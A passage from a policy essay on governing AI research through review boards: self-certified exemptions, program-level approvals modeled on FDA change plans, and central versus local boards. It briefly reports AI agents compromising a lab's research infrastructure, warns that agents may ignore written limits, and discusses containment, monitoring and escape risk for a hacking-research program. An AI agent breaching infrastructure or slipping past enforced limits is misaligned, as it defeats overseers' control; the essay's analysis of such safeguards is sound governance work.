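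The proposal drew about 280 comments, roughly half of them in favor. A large majority of commenters felt they could not judge a tool they had not seen. Some supporters complained that their boards took a long time to confirm exemptions. Some critics thought the categories were so nuanced that even experienced staff might misapply them, and others expected researchers to enter misleading answers to "game the system". Other commenters replied that researchers could already mislead a board in an ordinary application. Some also doubted that a federal tool would protect a university if someone sued. One critic quoted in Relias Media's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete* called the tool "a terrible idea" that would have caused compliance problems.

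Officials accepted the complaint that commenters had not seen the proposed tool, and they left the tool out of the final rule. They still liked the idea and promised to ask for comments again if they developed one. They also dropped a proposal to require institutions to document their exemption decisions, so institutions could still choose who makes them.

HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, guidance written for the older rule and still posted, advises against letting researchers decide by themselves. It cites their conflict of interest and their lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations. But it accepts that a university may let researchers fill out a yes-or-no checklist, file it, and start work before anyone has read it, as long as the procedure produces correct answers.

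A cautious university can follow the federal recommendation that researchers not decide for themselves whether their projects are exempt. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* introduced a self-assessment tool but kept staff verification, citing that recommendation.

### Universities that let researchers decide

In April 2018, the University of California, Irvine, began letting researchers determine for themselves whether their projects are exempt. Under its *Exempt Self Determination Process and Updated Exempt Protocol Narrative* (2018), researchers keep the completed form with their records and apply to the board only if a change to the study substantially alters its risk or moves it into another tier. They now complete the process in the university's online system.

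According to UC Irvine's *The Exempt Self-Determination Process at UCI* (2025), a completed self-determination counts as the university's official confirmation that a study is exempt. If researchers send the board a study they could have exempted themselves, the board returns it. Without such a rule, nervous researchers and funders could gradually make optional board review customary.

Universities that let researchers decide whether their own projects are exempt still send some studies to the board. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* requires this if, for example, a study uses medical records, specifically recruits children or prisoners, takes place abroad, or involves a team member with a financial interest that must be disclosed. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) has a similar list and adds sensitive topics such as suicide and illegal behavior. Researchers can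 report whether most of these exceptions apply without interpreting a regulation.

At the University of Michigan, software can issue an exemption letter based on the researcher's answers to key questions, without review by the board. Researchers must still file an application, but they avoid the wait for a review.

Self-certification can greatly reduce a board's workload. *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* describes a "stunning drop" in formal submissions after one board let people certify that their projects were quality improvement, not research. But submissions would also drop if people wrongly certified risky projects.

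### How often do researchers get it wrong?

Between 2014 and 2017, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal funds, tested researchers' exemption decisions. Investigators at ten volunteer universities answered an online questionnaire, or "wizard", about 542 studies, and each university's board independently judged the same studies. The questionnaire took less than 15 minutes on average. The wizard's developers describe the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

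| Outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| The wizard and the board agreed | About 214 |
| They disagreed because the university's rules were stricter than federal ones | At least 10 |
| They disagreed because the investigator misunderstood the exempt categories | Up to 23 |
| They disagreed for other reasons | About 17 |
| The wizard did not fully process the study | 278 |

The wizard and the boards agreed on 81% of the 264 studies that the wizard fully processed. The developers suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94% without the stricter local rules and the misunderstandings. It is fair to discount the local rules, and doing so would raise agreement to about 85%. It makes less sense to discount the misunderstandings, because they are the mistakes that self-certification would produce.

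The wizard also set aside about 30% of the studies for features such as vulnerable participants, and another 120 because researchers' answers suggested confusion about the terms "research" and "human subjects". Researchers evidently have trouble applying legal definitions, even to studies they know well.

Some mistakes only waste time, as when researchers request expedited review for studies that could have been exempt. A hospital's IRB supervisor quoted in *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) had seen this happen. The worrying mistake is to exempt a study that needs review. The wizard's developers do not report how many of the roughly 50 disagreements were of this kind, so we can't tell from the 81% figure whether self-certification is safe. They did find one dangerous gap, which was that the wizard did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such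 as drug use or crimes, when researchers collected data that could identify people. They then added questions that send such studies to the board.

The pilot also gave researchers little reason to cheat. *IRB Wizard*, the instructions for Temple University, one of the participants, called the result "unofficial", and the board would still make its own decision. We can therefore learn something from the pilot about researchers' ignorance and confusion, but very little about their dishonesty.

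Boards also make the worrying mistake of exempting studies that need review. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* compared 313 approved protocols with the federal government's decision charts. The boards' decisions matched the charts for about 98% of the studies that had gone to full review and 94% of those that had received expedited review, but only 75% of the exempt ones. Of 60 exempt studies, ten (17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 28%) should have been reviewed, six by expedited review and four by the full board. Agreement with a board is therefore an imperfect measure of accuracy. A fairer test would have experts judge both the researchers' and the board's decisions on the same studies, and count wrongful exemptions separately.

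### What "NA" means at NeurIPS

AI researchers already self-certify when they submit papers to NeurIPS. Its checklist asks authors whether they have described the risks to any human subjects and obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "NA", and "NA" means the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects.

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) offer an ordinary example in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. They trained small models to generate images and others to detect the fakes. They answered "NA" to both questions about people and to one about safeguards against misuse, and left the justification blank each time. The answers look reasonable. Some of the images were medical, but reusing public images that can't be traced to a patient normally falls outside the Common Rule. One sentence of justification would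 have saved readers from working that out themselves.

One paper can't show how often authors answer correctly, but the form makes mistakes hard to find. An author who wrongly assumed that paid crowdworkers didn't count as human subjects could also write "NA" and leave the justification blank. Authors who did get approval are told to omit the approving institution's name from their initial submission to preserve anonymity, so a reviewer can't confirm the approval with the board. Someone could measure the error rate by comparing the methods in a random sample of papers marked "NA" with the rules.

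The safeguards question is even less reliable, because answering "NA" means that the paper "poses no such risks". Authors can answer the human subjects question largely from the facts of their study, but to answer this one they have to judge how dangerous their own work is.

### A form for AI research

An AI board's form should ask about facts wherever possible. It could consist of five questions, with any "yes" sending the project to a specialist:

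| Question | Who else could check the answer |
|---|---|
| Will any training run exceed the computing threshold? | Whoever owns the computers |
| Will anyone on the project handle a frontier model's weights? | The company that developed the model |
| Will you train or test a model for a capability on the board's list? | Colleagues who see the code and results |
| Will you use data on the board's list, such as data on how viruses evade immunity? | Whoever supplies the data |
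| Are you unsure of any answer, or has a colleague raised a concern about catastrophic misuse? | The rest of the team |

The last question lets honest but confused researchers get help from a specialist. If 5% of 20,000 projects a year answered "yes" to it and a specialist spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 250 hours. A board whose reviewers have 10,000 hours could manage that, but not if half the projects needed a person, as in the wizard pilot.

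Everyone else would immediately receive a dated receipt with their answers and the version of the list they used, and could start work. If the board later added a capability to the list, the receipt would show that the project was properly exempt when it began. The institution could not add questions or insist on confirming the answers.

The receipt should also protect researchers from punishment for honest mistakes, as long as they report a mistake when they discover it. Critics of the 2015 tool were right that this kind of protection might not extend to lawsuits. A regulator can promise not to fine a researcher who answered in good faith, but that promise shouldn't stop injured people from suing.

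Deliberately false answers should carry penalties, such as a fine and loss of the right to self-certify. These should apply to the people responsible, including any manager who ordered the false answer, and not to the whole university, because a university that could be penalized would start checking every form.

### A researcher with a reason to lie

Suppose a start-up is adapting a biology model to a listed capability and expects the delay from referral to cost $50,000. If a false answer had a 2% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 million for honesty to be cheaper. With a 20% chance, it would have to exceed $250,000. If the delay would cost $10 million, even a 20% chance would require a fine of more than $50 million, which a start-up probably couldn't pay.

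Fines alone won't stop someone with a great deal to gain. The form helps because anyone who lies on it must make a specific false statement that other people can expose. For example, a team that denied using certain data would have trouble explaining a contract to buy them. The owner of the computers could countersign the first answer, and every member of the team could receive a copy of the certificate and a protected way to dispute it.

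Some determined liars would still get through, especially people working alone with public models and data. But an official who relied on their project descriptions would probably miss them too. Asking for longer descriptions would burden honest applicants and give liars more space to sound convincing.

### A researcher who doesn't see the danger

Suppose a team wants to improve gene therapy, which often uses a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. The patient's immune system may destroy the virus first, so the team trains a model to redesign the virus's outer shell to avoid detection. The team might sincerely answer "no" if asked whether the project could contribute to a catastrophe, but it would answer "yes" if asked whether the project will use data on how viruses evade immunity. A specialist could then consider whether the model would also work on dangerous viruses.

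Penalties won't help here because the team isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training might help, but a well-chosen question takes less effort and doesn't require every researcher to become an expert in biosecurity.

The form would fail if nobody had thought to list that kind of data, just as the wizard's questions did not properly cover drug use and crime. An experienced official might notice the omission if the application happened to mention the relevant detail. For a few fields with a record of such surprises, the board could require a short conversation with a specialist before the first project. Requiring this in every field would bring back the determinations that self-certification was meant to replace.

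## Should approval cover one experiment or a whole program?

Self-certification would clear most AI projects, but the few that go to full review need approval that allows for constant change. IRBs require researchers to get permission before changing a study, which suits clinical trials. Doctors settle the dose, the number of patients and the main measurement before they enroll anyone, because changing them halfway could endanger patients or bias the result. Even an "adaptive" trial, which may drop a dose that isn't working, follows rules the researchers wrote at the start.

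A machine learning researcher may train a small model, look at the results an hour later, change the data or a setting, and try again, many times a day. Each experiment depends on the results of the last, so nobody could describe them all in advance.

### How many experiments would a board have to read?

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem much worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released in November, measured how much research work the company's agents do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may have come from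 researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, about eleven times the earlier figure, as The Rundown AI also reports. At the busiest point of an average day, over two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once. An agent can spend hours fixing a bug, so running time doesn't measure the number of experiments. But in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown.

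Suppose ten researchers each use four agents, and each agent starts five training runs a day. The team would start 200 runs a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each run, reviewing this one team would take 12,500 hours, more than the 10,000 hours that the board in the earlier example had for all its projects.

People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and in September high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. A reviewer would therefore learn more by examining the direction of the work, which a person chose and can explain, than by reading thousands of variations. Under program approval, reviewers assess that direction and grant one standing approval for a line of work within stated limits.

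### Standing approval at an IRB

Some IRBs already approve "umbrella" protocols that cover a group of similar studies. A psychology laboratory might get approval for memory tests on healthy adults, lasting up to an hour and using any list of harmless words. The researchers could then change the words freely, but they would need an amendment, a formal change to the approved protocol, before recruiting children. An umbrella protocol saves work only if the board approves limits like these, because if it approved one particular list of words, every new list would need an amendment.

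The Common Rule also lets researchers change a study without waiting for approval when they need to remove an immediate hazard to participants. An AI team should likewise be free to act against an immediate hazard, for example by disconnecting a server, without waiting for approval.

The revised Common Rule dropped yearly review by default for expedited studies and for studies with only data analysis left. A low-risk study can therefore continue for years without another review as long as it stays the same. A dangerous AI program instead needs freedom to change within limits and a fixed date for reviewing the whole program again.

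### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI have a similar problem. Retraining can improve a device, but a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. The agency took a median of 162 days to clear the AI devices it authorized in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. In December 2022, Congress provided for a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a maker get future changes approved along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the process:

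1. The maker describes each planned change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use.
2. The maker writes a protocol for carrying out each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the scores needed to pass them, and how users will learn of the update.
3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.
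4. The FDA reviews the plan and the device, and authorizes them together.
5. Before each update, the maker checks that the plan includes the change and runs the tests, comparing the new version with both the original and the most recent one. If the update passes, the maker records it and releases it without asking the FDA.
6. If the update fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the result and abandons the change.
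7. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. So will most changes to the plan itself.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm that detects when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it under the plan and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The plan has no tests for this ability, so the maker needs a new submission to advertise it. In catastrophic-risk work, the appearance of a dangerous ability should be enough to trigger a new review, whether or not anyone intends to use it.

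*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in use. Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for a disease that scars the lungs. An update let it also consider the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The team, which included people from the company that makes Fibresolve, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the team only had to show that the new version was not worse by more than ten percentage points. The company could test its own work because this margin was set in advance and couldn't be changed afterwards.

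Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 had such a plan, though the FDA didn't finalize its guidance until that December. A more lasting problem, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), is that the plans cover only changes the maker can foresee, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. Researchers can foresee even less, since they run experiments to find out what they don't know. An approval for AI research should therefore set boundaries and allow any change inside them, instead of listing the permitted changes.

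### A year of research on automated hacking

Suppose a university team wants to learn whether practice makes a model better at breaking into computers, and whether a monitoring program can catch it in the act. At the start, the team's best model succeeds in 10% of a reserved set of test break-ins. The panel might approve a year's work within these limits:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Models | Two named models that anyone can download, and versions the team trains from them |
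| Capabilities | Finding and exploiting flaws in old software that already has fixes; no programs that spread by themselves |
| Compute | 10^22 operations in total, or about $14,000 at the earlier rental price |
| Containment | An isolated network with no internet connection; the weights of trained models stay there |
| Staff | Eight named researchers, plus agents that cannot change their own permissions |
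| Stopping points | A model succeeds in 20% of the test break-ins, or anything escapes from the network |

The team would keep a log of all its experiments. It would treat changes during the year as follows:

| Change | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| Agents try 3,000 combinations of training settings | Neither notice nor approval |
| The team practices on other old programs that have fixes | Neither notice nor approval |
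| The team adds a second monitoring program | Neither notice nor approval |
| A researcher leaves and an equally qualified one takes over | Notice |
| The team moves to another network with the same protections | Notice |
| The team switches to a newer, more capable model | Fresh approval |
| The team wants to attack software whose flaws have no fix yet | Fresh approval |
| The team wants to connect a model to the internet or release it | Fresh approval |

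Notice would mean telling the board within, say, five working days and carrying on. It suits changes the board would need to know about in an emergency, such as who has access to a model or where it is. Fresh approval is appropriate when a change undermines the panel's reasons for approving the program. For example, the panel judged the danger from what the two original models could do, so its judgment doesn't cover a much more capable model.

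If a model reached 20% in August, the team would stop training it, secure it, and ask the panel before going further. The team could continue the monitoring program with the weaker versions.

Agents might ignore or misunderstand written limits, so the computers should enforce as many as possible. The network could block a job that would exceed the compute limit. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that, when AI systems modify themselves, developers separate the power to propose a change from the power to approve it, and keep traceable versions so they can undo mistakes. It also warns that a different checker isn't necessarily independent. A second copy of the agent that proposed an experiment, for example, might make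 the same mistake about whether the experiment was allowed.

### Companies' own frameworks

The largest developers already govern their whole research programs through safety frameworks, which some state laws require them to publish. In a typical framework, the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits to precautions if a model reaches them. These frameworks resemble program approvals, except that each company writes its own.

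Narrow restrictions can still affect research. On August 7, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's framework, so OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. The restriction was much narrower than the federal suspensions that halted unrelated studies at American universities.

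Restricting Astra would achieve little if researchers could run the restricted experiments on another model that was nearly as capable. OpenAI's figures don't show whether researchers did this, but a program approval should prevent it by basing its limits on capabilities as well as on model names.

OpenAI also wrote the thresholds and judged the evidence, and it can revise the framework, whereas a device maker generally needs the FDA's agreement to revise its plan. An outside panel that wrote the thresholds from scratch might set worse ones, because the company knows its models better. It would make more sense for the company to draft the thresholds and for the panel to approve them and any later changes.

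### Could a broad approval become a blank check?

A team could ask for approval of "research on AI security", which would cover almost anything. Researchers have an obvious reason to want broad limits, and a busy panel may agree to them so that it has fewer applications to review later. The EU's AI Act leaves room for broad limits because it lets a maker avoid a new assessment for changes defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. The FDA is stricter. Its August 2025 guidance does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

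A panel could test the wording of the limits before approving them. Two specialists would each receive the draft limits and 20 hypothetical changes, and decide separately which changes the limits allowed. If they disagreed about several, the team would have to rewrite the limits.

Risk can build up even under precise limits if they apply to each change separately. Suppose the hacking team needed fresh approval only when a single change raised a model's success rate by more than a fifth relative to its previous value. Twelve changes that each raised it by a tenth would take it from 10% to 31% without triggering a review. The 20% stopping point is a cumulative limit, which the team would reach at the eighth change. The FDA's comparison with the original device serves the same purpose, because an update that is only slightly worse than the previous version may be much worse than the original.

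The risk also grows with the number of experiments. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping containment, independently of the others, 50,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one escape. A panel that considered only one run at a time would badly underestimate the total risk. To reduce that risk, a panel could limit the number of runs or require an outside test of the containment after every 10,000 runs.

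Expiry dates help when the panel's assumptions go out of date. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so a panel might limit approval to six months instead of a year for programs that rely heavily on unattended agents. But renewal can easily become a formality. To avoid this, the panel should review the highest test scores, any incidents and a summary of the log, and ask whether it would approve the program if it were new.

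Incident triggers halt work after a specific event, such as an escape. They respond faster than an expiry date but miss gradual change. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a device's slow decline, because the decline is not a reportable event. A hacking model could likewise become dangerous without any single run looking like an incident.

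Cumulative limits address this only if the team's tests measure the right ability. They also apply to one program at a time. One team might train a model to find flaws in software while another trains a model to move through a network unnoticed. Both teams could stay within their limits, and someone could still combine the two models. A panel that knew about both programs could set a joint limit, but if different boards had approved them, both boards might miss the combined risk.

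## Should there be one central board or many local ones?

A single board would at least know about all the programs. Medical research has sometimes replaced many boards with one, though it did so to avoid duplicate reviews. Until recently, a trial at 40 hospitals might go to 40 boards, all reading the same protocol.

CTTI, a group that works to improve clinical trials, reports in *IMPACT-AFib Shares Successes and Lessons Learned from Use of Single IRB* that this caused long delays and led to different changes to the protocol or consent form at different sites. Bhatt, a trial researcher, said, "Once you have seen one local IRB, you have seen one local IRB," in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Observational study highlights differences in IRB start-up times*.

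Extra boards might even make a study less safe. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* recounts a 2010 argument by Jerry Menikoff that responsibility becomes diffuse when many boards review one study. Each board can assume another will catch a serious problem.

### One decision for every site

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, decided in 2016 to require single review, in which one board's decision binds every site. Its director wrote in *NIH new policy single IRB for multi-site studies* (Collins, 2016) that separate reviews at each site added time but generally did not "meaningfully enhance protections". The policy took effect in January 2018 and covers NIH-funded studies in which several American sites follow the same protocol.

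A similar Common Rule requirement followed in January 2020 for most federally funded research involving more than one American institution. *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule* (Dove, 2019) describes two exceptions, one where a law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, and the other where the funding agency documents that single review would be inappropriate. Institutions had always been free to share a board but rarely did, partly because they feared legal liability. In one analysis of the public comments, 60% of respondents opposed the mandate. Britain had already decided in 2004 that one health service committee's opinion would hold across the country.

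Institutions put single review into practice through reliance agreements, in which an institution accepts the decisions of an outside board and the two divide the duties. The board typically judges the risks and the consent form and handles later reviews. The institution supervises its own researchers and makes sure they follow state law. Negotiating a new agreement for every study took months, so NIH paid for a master agreement called SMART IRB, which an institution signs once and can use for any number of studies. More than 1,300 institutions have joined.

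### Did single review save time?

The INVESTED trial, which compared two influenza vaccines in high-risk heart patients, tested the new system during its first year. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* (Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 13 sites that ceded review to the central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at the single site that did not. IFP presents this as a 33% improvement, but anything unusual about that one site could explain the gap. The 81-day average is about a fifth shorter than the published average of 103 days for academic medical centers.

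The ceding sites also faced higher initial costs and more administrative work, which IFP attributes to their unfamiliarity with the process. Only 47% of the people involved said they were satisfied.

Central review seems to have been slower in a European study of brain injury. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports that hospitals under central review waited a median of 138 days, while those that needed only their own board's approval waited 50. Only ten hospitals were in the second group, and their countries may have differed in other ways. Among the central systems, the median was 98 days where one approval covered the whole country, but 189 where other hospitals had to add an extensive review of their own. A central board probably saves time only if it replaces the local reviews, because otherwise it adds a step.

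Single review also takes practice. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which the first institution took 11 months to get approval from a shared board, while later ones averaged about a month. Johnson, Kasimatis Singleton and colleagues (2022), in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, similarly found that research teams were confused at the start, but those that had been through the process before did better.

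Later evaluations have not settled how much time the policy saves. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a workshop of people from 47 institutions, agencies and boards. Many attendees felt that the policy had moved the burden onto research teams or even increased it. Nobody yet had the systems to test whether studies routinely started sooner. For simple, low-risk studies, coordinating all the sites often took more effort than getting each local board's approval. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* (Morain, Bollinger and colleagues, 2024) concludes that single review may save some time but that its effect on research participants' safety is less clear.

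### How local review came back

A central board can't know everything about each site. State laws on consent differ, and a treatment that is standard at one hospital may be unusual at another. Sites are therefore supposed to tell the board about their "local context".

Many institutions have used this as a reason to keep reviewing. Green and colleagues report that most still require researchers to submit the study internally, and that some of these internal reviews are equivalent to a full IRB review. In INVESTED, some sites ceded review and then did part of it anyway. Institutions understandably want to see the study, because they remain responsible for research on their premises and their radiation safety or pharmacy committees may use the same software as the IRB. But neither reason requires them to decide again whether the risks are acceptable.

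Local context may get too little attention in review. Morain and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, and 18 of 20 agreed that local context review should protect the participants at each site. Only nine thought current procedures adequately considered who those participants were.

StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke trials, shows that a central board can work for a long time if somebody keeps simplifying it. *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Cincinnati board that has reviewed the network's trials since 2014. More than 800 sites have signed the board's reliance agreement. In a sample of ten sites from one trial, 29 of the 48 changes the board approved were staff changes, so it handed most staff checks back to the sites. It also sent institutions a memo telling them which reviews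 to stop doing. The paper was written by the people who run the system, and they concede that independent boards may be faster.

The FDA has been slower to require single review in the trials it regulates. It proposed a rule in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). Nearly four years later, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early clinical trials, still described the agency as "considering rulemaking". Rulemaking can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026). Without a rule, each site in a privately funded trial may conduct its own review.

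### Should researchers choose their board?

Under the Common Rule, the funding agency names the single board or accepts the lead institution's proposal. IFP would let federally funded researchers choose any qualified outside board, even for a study at one university. The university would have to accept the choice as a condition of receiving federal money. It could use a standard form to report local laws and required safety approvals, but it could not reopen the ethical questions. The board's fee would be listed in the grant budget instead of being included in the university's overhead, so researchers could compare prices.

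Researchers already have some reason to prefer independent boards. These boards seem to be faster, though the evidence is thin, and they charge industry sponsors about as much as universities' boards do. They also specialize, so a large independent board may review hundreds of complex trials of a kind that a university's board sees once a year. And an outside board has no stake in the university's reputation or income. In the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, the university had licensed rights to a company that also paid for much of its research, and the people overseeing the trial were mostly the university's own faculty.

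Drug companies increasingly use independent boards, which reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Four New York medical centers founded an outside board in 1998 because their own boards were often too slow to attract industry trials.

The proposal's complaint process could undermine it. A university that thought an outside board had approved an unethical study could complain to federal officials, and the study would pause while they investigated. A university that wanted to keep control could file complaints instead of demanding extra forms.

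The more common objection is that boards would compete by being lenient. IFP replies that every board must follow the same regulations, that a failed audit can put a board out of business, and that accreditation and spot checks would keep standards high. But GAO found that federal inspectors rarely visit boards.

### A fictitious trial

Congress asked GAO to investigate whether researchers were shopping for quick, cheap approval, as Medical Device Daily reported. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO's investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators sent the study plan to three independent boards.

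Two of the boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. An employee of one called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board approved it unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes described the plan as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told this board that the FDA had cleared the device. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown that the claim was false.

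GAO also set up a fake board whose office was a mailbox and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company that wanted to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery sent it a protocol, and five other companies inquired. The health department listed the fake board in its directory without checking whether it existed.

GAO's test weakens IFP's reply, because the board that approved the plan worked under the same regulations as the two that didn't. But one approval in three is not an estimate of how often commercial boards fail, because GAO picked boards with light paperwork. The test also doesn't show that university boards are stricter, since GAO didn't try any.

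A researcher who can choose among boards needs only one lenient board, so the fact that two boards caught the problem offers limited reassurance. Suppose 5% of boards would approve a dangerous study. A researcher who could try ten boards, chosen at random, would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that would approve it. Choice among boards would be safer if each new board saw any earlier refusals and the reasons for them.

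### Would one board suit AI?

Single review should work better for frontier AI than it has for medicine. Few organizations can spend $140 million on a training run, so one board could review most frontier work, and its repeat applicants would soon learn its requirements. Small teams that build dangerous biology models would be new to the process, but the board could give each a contact person, as StrokeNet does for its sites.

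A single board would also get more practice. In the earlier example, 38 projects a year reached full review. If 40 universities and companies each had their own board, a typical board would see about one such project a year and would never get good at judging them.

A central board would, however, make the same mistake everywhere. Whether this is worse than having many boards make different mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose ten laboratories plan experiments with the same hidden danger, and any board has a 10% chance of missing it. If each laboratory has its own board and the boards err independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one experiment goes ahead. With one board that treats all ten alike, the chance is 10%, but if the board misses the danger, all ten go ahead. One board is therefore safer if a single experiment is enough to cause a catastrophe.

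Harmless research, by contrast, is better served by many boards. Suppose ten laboratories want to study the same useful question, and any board has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. If each laboratory has its own independent board, at least one will almost certainly get to do the work, whereas a single central board would leave a 10% chance that nobody does. Real boards would share some blind spots, which would reduce the difference between one board and many for both dangerous and harmless research, but the comparison is still a good reason to centralize review of the few dangerous projects and leave the rest alone.

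A central board is also easier to capture, because a company, or a group that wants to stop AI research altogether, would only have to win over one board. Separate boards are a poor defense against this if each company appoints its own. It would be better to publish the central board's reasons, with dangerous details removed, and to have outsiders test the board with planted applications.

Letting AI developers choose among competing boards would be a mistake for catastrophic-risk work. A drug company that picks a careless board may have to compensate the patients it injures, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The government could still get some of the benefits of competition by inviting organizations to bid for a fixed term as the central board. The government would then choose the board instead of the developers, and a slow or careless board could lose the contract.

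### One new board and no others

Under this split, the central board would review projects on the closed list, IRBs would continue to protect human subjects, and everything else would go to no board at all:

| Project | Central AI board | IRB |
|---|---|---|
| A linguist tests how well chatbots translate Welsh legal terms | No | No |
| Psychologists study how volunteers react to a chatbot's advice | No | Yes |
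| A team trains a model to predict which mutations make a virus spread more easily | Yes | No |
| Volunteers plan how to grow a pathogen, some with a chatbot's help | Yes, for the danger to outsiders | Yes, for consent, pay and privacy |

In the last case, neither board should repeat the other's work. The central board would not edit the consent form, for example.

Universities and companies would be tempted to add their own AI committees, as hospitals did, citing local context. The central board does need some local facts, such as who can enter the server room and whether the network is really isolated, but a short standard form could cover these. An institution should also be free to refuse to host a dangerous experiment, since so few projects are involved that a veto would do little harm. But it should not be able to require a second application.

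The central board would need a reserve panel. StrokeNet added an independent board in 2020 because a public university could not hire staff quickly enough when the work increased. A reserve panel for AI could use the same rules and records as the central board, which would assign the cases so that applicants couldn't pick the more lenient panel.

This would leave biased hiring tools and surveillance software without a new board, which some people will object to. Their harms are real, but they come mostly from products in use, which regulators can examine without approving each experiment beforehand. A national board would have no authority over work abroad, so a company with teams in London and San Francisco might still need approval from two boards unless the two countries agreed to accept each other's decisions.

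## Who can review frontier AI work without a stake in it?

A central AI board would need members who understand frontier models. Most people who understand them work for the companies that build them, take money from those companies, or hope to join one. People without these ties are easier to trust but may miss problems in an experiment.

A reviewer's financial stake can be large. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public this year at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). At that valuation, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. A board member who kept that stake after joining would lose $200,000 if a board decision lowered the company's value by 1%.

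### What the IRB rules leave out

The Common Rule bars IRB members from reviewing any project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give information the board asks for. It also requires each board to have at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. A board that lacks needed expertise can invite specialists, who advise but don't vote.

These rules deal with the interests of individual members, but they do much less when the whole institution has an interest, as in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger. Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed, and he died four days later. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, the company that funded much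 of the institute's work. Both Wilson and the university held shares in Genovo. A university committee had examined Wilson's ties to the company and allowed them with conditions.

Nobody has shown that money caused the mistakes in the trial. The consent form left out the deaths of monkeys given high doses of a similar virus, and scientists who owned no shares might have left them out too. But recusal could not have removed the conflict of interest, because most of the people overseeing the trial worked for a university that stood to gain from it. On a five-person board with one outsider, the other four members can outvote that person.

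An AI company's own review board would have the same problem. If every member with a financial interest in the company had to recuse themselves, the outside member might be the only one left.

### What expertise adds

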